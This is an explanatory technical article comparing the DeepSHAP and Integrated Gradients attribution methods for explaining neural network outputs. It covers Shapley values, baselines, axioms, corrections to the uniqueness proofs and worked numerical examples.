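# DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients compared as attribution methods for deep neural network classifiers

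## What an attribution method computes

DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients are two methods for explaining a single output of a deep neural network. Each method gives every feature of the input a number that represents how much that feature contributed to the output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph that the network has labelled "goldfinch", the words of a text, or laboratory measurements. Both methods date from 2017 and apply to the same kinds of network, but they don't always give a feature the same number.

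### The score and its slope

An image classifier turns the numbers in an image into one raw score per class. This raw score is the logit. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Explanations usually target the logit rather than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) argues that the logit is the cleaner measure of a class, because the class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives another reason, using a sigmoid, the two-class relative of the softmax. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂ and both features start at 0, so the probability starts at 0.5. If x₁ rises to 50 and x₂ stays at 0, the probability rises to practically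 1, and x₁ gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. If x₁ and x₂ each rise to 100, the probability is still practically 1, but each feature gets a credit of 0.25. In the second case, x₁ adds twice as much to the logit as in the first but gets half the credit.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, departs from this convention by defining the network's output as a number between 0 and 1. Anyone comparing two methods should check that both explain the same output.

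The gradient of a logit gives one slope per feature, which is how fast the logit would change if that feature alone changed by a tiny amount. In a linear model the slopes are the weights and are the same everywhere, but in a deep network they vary from input to input. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network near one image by a linear function, took the size of each pixel's slope (the largest across its colour channels) and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map. The map takes very little computation because one backward pass through the network yields every slope. It tends to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes.

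Noise is arguably the smaller problem. Many networks are built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example of what can go wrong:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a model has one feature, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x no credit, even though x alone accounts for the change in output. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a version with two features, where the output rises with their sum and levels off once the sum reaches 1. When both features equal 1, both slopes are zero. Setting either feature to 0 also leaves the output unchanged, because the sum is still 1. Deleting features one at a time therefore gives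 neither feature any credit, just as the gradient does.

### Contribution compared with what?

An attribution is meant to divide the output that the network produced among the input features, whereas a gradient describes how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Each feature gets one number, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknowns as features but only one output to divide, so infinitely many divisions are possible without further requirements.

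People blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and Sundararajan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to neural networks. A network needs a value in every input position, so the analyst can't simply leave out a pixel. Instead, the analyst supplies a second input, the baseline, whose values represent absence. A common baseline for images is an all-black picture. For text, it is often a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word.

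Even a linear model needs a baseline. Crediting each feature with its coefficient times its value implicitly compares every feature with zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that uses height, weight and gender. The same man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data encode male as 0 and −10 if they encode male as 1, even though the two models are equivalent.

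A feature value of zero can also be meaningful. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its features. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline would give it no importance because it equals the baseline. With a black baseline, the method also gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale.

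Once there is a baseline x′ for the input x, one requirement is close to universal in this family of methods. Completeness means that the attributions φᵢ add up to the change in output between the two:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Suppose the "goldfinch" logit is 2 for the black image and 11 for the photograph. The attributions must then sum to 9. This property is called completeness, and also efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta. It matters most when people use the score itself and not just the winning label. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums. Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the pixels, so giving all 9 points to the top-left pixel would satisfy it.

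Readers usually see image attributions as heat maps, which can look different just because they were drawn differently. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* sums each pixel's attributions across the colour channels, takes the absolute value, and caps the result at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate the colour scale. Taking the absolute value makes a pixel that lowered the score look as bright as one that raised it by the same amount. For retinal scans, Sundararajan and colleagues instead drew positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. Their map showed positive attribution around the edges of lesions and negative attribution inside them, a pattern that absolute values would have hidden.

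### The Shapley value

The best-known way of adding requirements comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should share what they earn together. A game, in this sense, is a table that lists for every subset S of the players the amount v(S) that the subset would earn. Chen, Covert and colleagues picture a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day, and the problem is how to pay them. Under the Shapley value, the employees arrive one at a time, each gets credit for the change in profit on arrival, and the final share is the average over all possible orders of arrival. With N the set of all players and d their number, player i receives

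$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of i, which is what i adds to the group S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

For example, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced DeepSHAP, uses a two-player game in which the players are fever and cough. The "sickness score" is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with either one alone, and 2 with both.

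| Order of arrival | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 1 |

Each symptom gets 1, and the shares add up to the score of 2. Removing one symptom at a time from the full pair would instead give each symptom −3, for a total of −6. Lundberg and Lee also asked people recruited online to divide the credit in this game and a second one, and found that the answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods they tried.

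The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule that meets four conditions together. The shares add up to the total. Interchangeable players get equal shares. A player who never changes the total gets nothing. If one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

### Turning a model into a game

A classifier is not yet a game, because nobody can run it on a subset of pixels. The simplest repair is to let the present features keep their values from the input and to give the absent ones their baseline values:

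$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the Shapley value of this game Baseline Shapley. One of their examples is the function (x₁ + x₂)³ with the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zero for both features, so the output to divide is 6³ = 216. Changing x₁ from its baseline first raises the output from 0 to 125, and changing x₂ adds the remaining 91. In the reverse order, x₂ adds 1 and x₁ adds 215. Baseline Shapley averages the two orders, which gives 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂. Either order on its own would also satisfy completeness, but the shares would be very different.

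One can also remove features in other ways, for instance by averaging the output over the values that the missing features tend to take given the ones that are present. That makes a different game, with different Shapley values for the same prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi think this makes the usual appeal to uniqueness meaningless, and it's hard to disagree, because the theorem picks out a single division only after the analyst has chosen the game.

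The more immediate obstacle is the amount of computation. The formula needs the output for every subset of features, which means 2ᵈ runs of the model for d features. Ten features need 1,024 runs and twenty need about a million. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the limit of exact computation at about twenty features. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so the number of runs would have 3,011 digits. A general shortcut is unlikely because the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

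One can sample orders of arrival at random instead of going through them all. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order for that small image takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas Integrated Gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. They also suspect that the hybrid inputs, part photograph and part black, are so unlike the training data that the network's outputs on them could distort the attributions.

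### The two methods and four views of them

DeepSHAP is a fast approximation to the Shapley value. It builds on Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network layer by layer. DeepSHAP averages the resulting attributions over a background set of many baselines, usually training examples. The 2017 version used the average input as its only baseline, but *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the attributions should be averaged, not the inputs. Chen, Covert and colleagues class DeepSHAP as a biased estimate, which means its error does not average out.

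Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from one baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature. In the earlier example of the curve that flattens, x moves from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is ½. Multiplying ½ by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in output.

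Many would say that Integrated Gradients has a stronger theoretical basis than DeepSHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it around conditions that they think every attribution method should meet. One is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. DeepLIFT violates this condition, and Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) concede in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that DeepSHAP is not guaranteed to meet it. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients is unique, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since given four sets of conditions that each uniquely identify it within a class of methods.

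Supporters of DeepSHAP can argue that if the Shapley value is the right way to divide a prediction among the input features, a quick approximation that uses many real examples as baselines may be more useful in practice than an exact calculation of a different quantity. Chen and colleagues report that DeepSHAP's explanations are as good as those from methods that treat the model as a black box, and take a tenth of the time or less. Integrated Gradients is not a black-box method, so that speed advantage doesn't apply to this comparison.

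DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients may be nearly the same method with different baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT from one baseline to many, just as Expected Gradients extends Integrated Gradients. On this view, comparing DeepSHAP with ordinary Integrated Gradients largely means comparing many baselines with one.

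Some researchers would trust neither method without a test. Wang and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy all the usual axioms and still produce nothing useful, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Such tests are hard to design. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would separate the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the network or the side effects of altering the images.

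## The case for Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients addresses saturation, where a network's output flattens and a feature can have no gradient even though it produced the whole output. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the method's inventors on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, gives a real example. An image classifier gave a photograph of a fireboat a probability of 0.999961 for the label "fireboat". Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value and adding up the products accounted for only 0.000046 of that score. In a map of these products, the brightest area was below a bridge and had nothing to do with the boat.

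The researchers then dimmed the photograph in steps until it was black and ran the classifier on each version. The score rose sharply at very low brightness and stayed flat above a fifth of the original brightness. In the dark versions, where the score was still changing, the gradients were largest on the boat and its spout of water. Averaging gradients over all brightness levels therefore captures the effect of these pixels, which the gradient at full brightness misses. The same averaging gave the full credit of 1 in the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2.

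### Formula and algorithm

For an input x and a baseline x′, feature i receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At any point on the line, multiplying each feature's slope by its total change and summing over the features gives the rate at which the output changes with α. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the full change in output.

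In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The procedure is short:

1. Choose the output to explain, the baseline and the number of steps m.
2. Create m evenly spaced inputs on the line, ending with the real input.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at each of them.
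4. Average the gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by the feature's change from the baseline.
6. Add up the attributions and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′). If the two are too far apart, increase m and repeat.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that their usual 20 to 300 steps come within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the exact value is 1, the sum gives 0.90 with 20 steps, 0.96 with 50 and 0.993 with 300. The comparison in step 6 is useful because it can be made without knowing the right explanation, but it only detects errors in the total, so errors in individual features can cancel and go unnoticed.

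The method has also helped people find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a chemistry model and noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms. A flaw in the architecture made all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contribute identically to the output.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues start from two requirements. The first is sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients fail this requirement, as the saturation example shows. The second is implementation invariance: networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions. Two training runs can produce different weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd if the explanation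 depended on which run the analyst used.

Integrated Gradients is implementation invariant because it uses only the gradients of the overall function. DeepLIFT, on which DeepSHAP rests, replaces the slope of each ReLU with a ratio: the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. Once several features feed into the same unit, the chain rule no longer holds for such ratios, so the result can depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

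$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner calculations differ only when x₁ is below 1, and in that case both networks output 0, so the networks compute the same function. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zero, the output to divide between the two inputs is 1.

| Method and network | x₁ | x₂ |
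|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, f or g | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, f | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, g | 2 | −1 |

On the straight line, the output stays at 0 for the first half. After that, x₁ has a slope of 1 and x₂ a slope of −1, so Integrated Gradients multiplies each slope by half the feature's change. DeepLIFT gets the same answer for f because the input to the last ReLU rises by 2 and its output by 1, a ratio of ½. In g, the input and output of the last ReLU both rise by 1, so DeepLIFT doesn't halve the contributions.

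DeepSHAP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product x₁x₂x₃, where every feature is 1 and the baseline is zero. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, DeepSHAP gives ¼ to each of them and ½ to x₃. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, DeepSHAP gives ½ to x₁ and ¼ to each of the others. Integrated Gradients gives each feature ⅓ in both cases.

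This advantage is weaker for text. A language network converts each word into a list of learned numbers called an embedding, and Integrated Gradients has to use those numbers because there is no input halfway between two words. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse point out in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) that two networks can give the same output for every real input and still get different attributions because their embeddings differ.

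The remaining axioms are easier to accept. Dummy, symmetry and linearity adapt the Shapley value's conditions from players to features. The original conditions concern players who add nothing, interchangeable players and weighted sums of games, respectively. For features, symmetry applies only if the two interchangeable features also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Affine scale invariance is new. It requires the attributions to stay the same if, for example, we switch a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjust the model to match.

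Proportionality is more demanding. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value.

### From cost sharing to the straight line

Both proportionality and the formula for Integrated Gradients come from economics. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the underlying method in 1974. In a cost-sharing problem, several parties each demand some quantity of a service and must split the total cost, which is a function of their demands. Under the Aumann–Shapley method, all demands grow from zero in proportion, and each party pays its average marginal cost along the way for each unit it demands. Replacing demands with features and cost with the network's output gives Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

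Sundararajan and Najmi explain how Integrated Gradients relates to the ordinary Shapley value. Baseline Shapley switches each feature from its baseline value to its input value in one step. If each feature instead makes the same change in m small steps, and each step is treated as a separate player, a random order of the players is a random walk over a grid from the baseline to the input. As m grows, the features advance at nearly the same rate in almost every order, so the walks stay close to the diagonal of the grid. If the function is smooth, the Shapley values then converge to Integrated Gradients.

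The earlier example of (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, shows the convergence in numbers. Both features always have the same slope, 3(x₁ + x₂)². On the straight line the sum of the features is 6α, so the average slope is

$$\int_0^1 3(6\alpha)^2\,d\alpha = 36$$

Integrated Gradients therefore gives 5 × 36 = 180 to x₁ and 1 × 36 = 36 to x₂. Cutting the features into steps moves the Shapley value towards those numbers, and x₁ gets exactly 180 − 10/m:

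| Steps per feature | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| Limit (Integrated Gradients) | 180 | 36 |

### Two uniqueness results

Sundararajan and Najmi give uniqueness results for Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley. Both results use linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance, with completeness as part of the definition of the problem. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies these axioms and proportionality, while Baseline Shapley is the only one that satisfies them and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if raising a feature never lowers the output, then raising it in the input must not lower its attribution.

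The cubic example makes proportionality look attractive. One more unit of x₁ always has the same effect as one more unit of x₂, yet Baseline Shapley assigns 34 per unit to x₁ and 46 per unit to x₂. Integrated Gradients assigns 36 per unit to both. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a more extreme case, the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients divides the credit 100 to 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature half, a split they call naive. One could reply that setting either feature to zero makes the product zero, so an equal split isn't absurd if the goal is to measure the effect of removing a feature.

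Demand monotonicity has its own appeal, and Integrated Gradients violates it. Take the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero. At (2, 3), x₁ is the smaller feature all along the line and gets the full credit of 2. If x₁ rises to 4, x₂ becomes the smaller one and gets the full credit of 3, so x₁ drops from 2 to 0 even though raising it never lowers the output. Baseline Shapley moves x₁ from 1 to 1.5. (For a similar example, Sundararajan and Najmi print Baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but by their own definition both should be ½.)

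The same function shows how unstable Integrated Gradients can be. The method gives all the credit to x₁ at (2.99, 3) and all of it to x₂ at (3.01, 3). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that for networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no fixed limit on how much the attributions change relative to a small change in the input. There is such a limit if the gradient changes smoothly.

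Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that preferring either method's answer for the minimum seemed "somewhat subjective". That seems right, so the choice between the two methods depends on which extra axiom one finds more convincing for the model at hand.

### Corrections to the proofs

The original uniqueness claim had two parts, both of which turned out to be false as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues argued first that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. A path method adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and in their argument each feature only increases or only decreases along that path. They argued second that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry.

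Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn object that the path claim borrows a theorem from cost sharing, where higher demand never reduces the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can go down as well as up. Their counterexample is the function x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 0), and a path between them that goes through (0, 1) and (1, 1). Attribution along this path satisfies all four axioms, but it gives x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of −1, although x₂ is 0 in both the baseline and the input.

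Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such routes by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the remaining methods are exactly the averages over routes without backtracking. Integrated Gradients belongs to this family, but so does Baseline Shapley, which averages over all the routes that switch one feature at a time. The repaired theorem therefore doesn't favour either method.

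The symmetry claim fails because symmetry only constrains the route when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, construct a route that is straight in those cases and curved in others. They call the example artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

They also correct the proof of completeness, which requires the function to have a gradient at almost every point on the line, not just at almost every point in the input space. The function max(x₁, x₂) breaks this condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where neither partial derivative exists at any point. This exception is narrow, and Sarpong and Commey note that analysts handle the kinks of ReLU networks with a standard substitute for the missing derivatives.

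The 2020 uniqueness results for Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley also had a gap. Sundararajan and Najmi derived both results by reducing attribution to cost sharing, but Lundstrom and colleagues found a counterexample to that reduction. The gap affected both methods equally, and adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom closes it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's later characterizations give Integrated Gradients a firmer theoretical basis, but each includes a condition that already excludes the Shapley value. One considers only methods that use a single path, and adds symmetry and affine scale invariance. Another uses proportionality, which they admit looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. A third requires that if one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its credit per unit must not be greater either. The last specifies the attributions for products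 of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, and extends them to other functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

### Credits that cancel

These axioms leave the choice of baseline open, and completeness permits large positive and negative attributions that cancel. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Its output was nearly flat except at the boundary between them, so one might expect points deep inside the same crescent to receive similar attributions. For some points, however, the straight line from the baseline ran mostly through the steep region at the boundary, and Integrated Gradients gave one coordinate a large positive attribution and the other a large negative one.

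Salek and Enguehard propose a further axiom to rule this out:

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |f(x) - f(x')|$$

One variant of Integrated Gradients replaces the straight-line path with one that avoids steep regions. Its axiom requires the absolute values of the attributions to sum to the absolute change in output, so positive and negative attributions can't cancel. This seems too strong as a general rule. For the function x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, every path attributes 3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The absolute values sum to 4, but the output changes by only 2. The negative attribution is correct because x₂ lowers the output, so cancellation can be a warning sign but isn't always an error.

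### Are the inputs on the line more natural?

Sundararajan and Najmi make one more argument for the straight line. With a black baseline, the intermediate images are dimmer versions of the photograph, whereas Baseline Shapley uses hybrids of photograph and black pixels. A dim photograph looks more like something a camera might produce, but neither they nor Sundararajan and colleagues tested whether the difference affects the attributions. The fireboat example gives some reason for doubt, because most of the change in score happened below a fifth of normal brightness. The gradients that mattered therefore came from images probably much darker than most of the training data.

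The argument also depends on the kind of data. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the all-zero baseline is not a valid input. Genetic data are harder still. Niwarthana and colleagues studied a Parkinson's disease classifier that combines brain scans with genetic variants, each of which a person carries in 0, 1 or 2 copies. The network has embeddings only for those three values, so Integrated Gradients cannot be applied to the raw genotypes. It can follow a straight line in embedding space, but that line passes through combinations that no one in the study had, and the researchers found large and erratic gradients there.

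Mixing features doesn't solve this problem. Niwarthana and colleagues note that KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling subsets of features, also creates combinations of variants that never occur together. Their method uses a path from baseline to input that passes through the genotypes of real participants, joined by short straight segments. It did better than Integrated Gradients when they removed and restored the highest-ranked variants and measured the change in the prediction. For data like these, the straight line isn't clearly more natural than the mixtures.

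## The case for DeepSHAP

Integrated Gradients handles saturation by computing gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. DeepLIFT, the method DeepSHAP builds on, uses only the two end points. It runs the network on both and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. One backward pass then divides the difference in the output among the input features.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

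Write Δx for the difference in a unit x between the two runs. If x feeds into a later unit t, DeepLIFT credits x with a contribution C, which is some part of Δt. Shrikumar and colleagues define the multiplier as the contribution per unit of change:

$$m_{\Delta x\,\Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x\,\Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier resembles a slope, but it covers the whole distance from baseline to input instead of a tiny step, so it can be nonzero where the gradient is zero. Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as slopes. If x reaches t through several units yⱼ, then

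$$m_{\Delta x\,\Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x\,\Delta y_j}\; m_{\Delta y_j\,\Delta t}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, derives this chain rule. Suppose x accounts for 30% of the change in y₁, and y₁ accounts for 10 points of the change in the output. Then x gets 3 points through y₁, and its total credit is the sum over all such routes. The derivation assumes that a unit's credit is divided among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to that unit. This is a sensible convention, but the Shapley value doesn't always follow it.

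Each kind of operation needs its own multiplier. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function with a single input, such as a ReLU, completeness leaves no choice, because the only input must get the whole change:

$$m_{\Delta x\,\Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

This is the Rescale rule. When Δx is close to 0, the ordinary gradient can replace the ratio, which avoids dividing by a very small number.

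The ratio also prevents sudden jumps in attribution. Take ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives x a credit of 0 just below the threshold. At x = 10.1, where the output is 0.1, it gives x a credit of 10.1 and leaves −10 for the constant. The Rescale rule gives x exactly 0.1.

### One network by hand

The minimum of two features makes a good exercise, because a network can compute it with a single ReLU:

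$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad r = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad f = x_1 - r$$

With the input (4, 3) and a baseline of zero, h = 1, r = 1 and f = 3. The backward pass goes as follows:

1. The output is x₁ − r, so r has a multiplier of −1 and the direct connection from x₁ has a multiplier of 1.
2. Both h and r rise by 1, so the Rescale ratio is 1. The multiplier from h to the output is 1 × (−1) = −1.
3. In h, x₁ has a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1. Through h, x₁ therefore gets −1 and x₂ gets 1.
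4. Adding both routes gives x₁ a total multiplier of 1 − 1 = 0. The total for x₂ is 1.
5. Multiplying by the changes of 4 and 3 gives attributions of 0 and 3.

The attributions add up to 3, as they should, but x₂ is assigned the full amount and x₁ gets 0. Integrated Gradients gives the same result. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is misleading because a minimum depends on both features, and the output would be 0 if either were 0.

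Their second rule, RevealCancel, is meant for such cases. It separates the positive and negative contributions to the ReLU's input, here 4 and −3, and treats them as two players in a Shapley game:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0+\Delta x^-)\big]$$

In this formula, f is the activation function and x⁰ is its input in the baseline run. The positive part raises the ReLU by 4 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, for an average of 2.5. The negative part changes it by 0 if it comes first and by −3 if it comes second, for an average of −1.5. Since the output subtracts r, x₁ receives 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and x₂ receives 1.5, which equal the Baseline Shapley values.

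The match is exact because there are only two features, one on each side. With more features, RevealCancel still has to split each side's total in proportion. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) at (3, 1, −2), with a baseline of zero and an output of 2, the results are:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| RevealCancel | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Baseline Shapley | 2.33 | 0.83 | −1.17 |

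Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe the Rescale and RevealCancel rules as versions of one approximation. It sorts the inputs to a unit into k groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group, and divides that value proportionally among the group's inputs. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would bring the result closer to the Shapley value, but computation grows exponentially with k.

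Rescale is sometimes preferable to RevealCancel. If small inputs below a unit's threshold are only noise, Rescale gives them no credit, while RevealCancel may give them some. Shrikumar and colleagues encountered this problem with simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences containing two particular patterns. Both Rescale and Integrated Gradients occasionally gave one of the patterns no positive credit. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed that, but the least noisy results came from keeping Rescale in the two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. On handwritten digits, they erased highly ranked pixels to turn one digit into another, and RevealCancel worked better than Rescale or Integrated Gradients. Chen, Lundberg and Lee use Rescale for the neural networks in their version of DeepSHAP, so RevealCancel's better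 results don't necessarily apply to it.

### From DeepLIFT to Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee arrived at DeepSHAP from the other direction. Their SHAP values are the Shapley values of a game in which v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. This expectation is hard to compute, so they simplify it in two steps. If the features are independent, one can average over the absent features without regard to the present ones. If the model is also linear, one can put the averages straight into the model:

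$$v(S) \approx f\big(x_S;\, E[x]_{N\setminus S}\big)$$

DeepSHAP approximates Baseline Shapley values with the mean input as the baseline. Lundberg and Lee built it on DeepLIFT because DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline and already satisfies completeness. They proposed using the mean input as DeepLIFT's baseline and replacing its hand-made rules with Shapley values computed for each component of the network.

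For an activation function with one input, the result is still the Rescale rule, because a single player gets the whole change. The improvement comes in operations with several inputs, above all max pooling, which outputs the largest of them. Shrikumar and colleagues had left open how to treat a maximum other than by using its gradient. In one of Lundberg and Lee's survey questions, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 quiz questions correctly, and the group earns $5, the highest individual score. The gradient of the maximum gives the first man all $5. The Shapley value gives the men $3, $2 and $0, because the second man would have earned $4 had he joined the group first. Lundberg and Lee also found a way to compute these shares for M inputs in about M² steps, whereas the general formula needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with M.

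### Averaging attributions instead of inputs

The weak point of the 2017 version is that it assumes a linear model, and linear models can be explained without DeepSHAP. Suppose a nonlinear model computes f(x) = |x|, which takes two ReLUs, and the background set consists of −1 and 1. At x = 1 the output is 1, the same as for both background examples, so there is no difference to explain. But the 2017 version compares x with the background mean, 0, where the output is 0, so it gives x a credit of 1.

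Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, therefore average the attributions over a background set D instead of averaging the inputs. Their justification starts from a game that fills in the absent features with values from each background example in turn:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D} f\big(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S}\big)$$

The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of v with fixed weights. The average over D can therefore move outside the formula, which leaves

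$$\phi_i(x; D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D}\phi_i(x; x')$$

Each term on the right is a Baseline Shapley value. Chen, Lundberg and Lee call the left-hand side the interventional Shapley value, because the game sets the present features to the input's values without adjusting the absent ones to fit. The game therefore ignores correlations between features, unlike the conditional expectation Lundberg and Lee started with. The attributions now add up to f(x) minus the average output over the background set, which is 1 − 1 = 0 in the example of |x|.

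However, the theorem applies to exact Shapley values. DeepSHAP replaces each term with a DeepLIFT attribution, and averaging cancels errors only when they have opposite signs. So the 2019 correction makes DeepSHAP estimate the right quantity, but it doesn't make the individual estimates more accurate.

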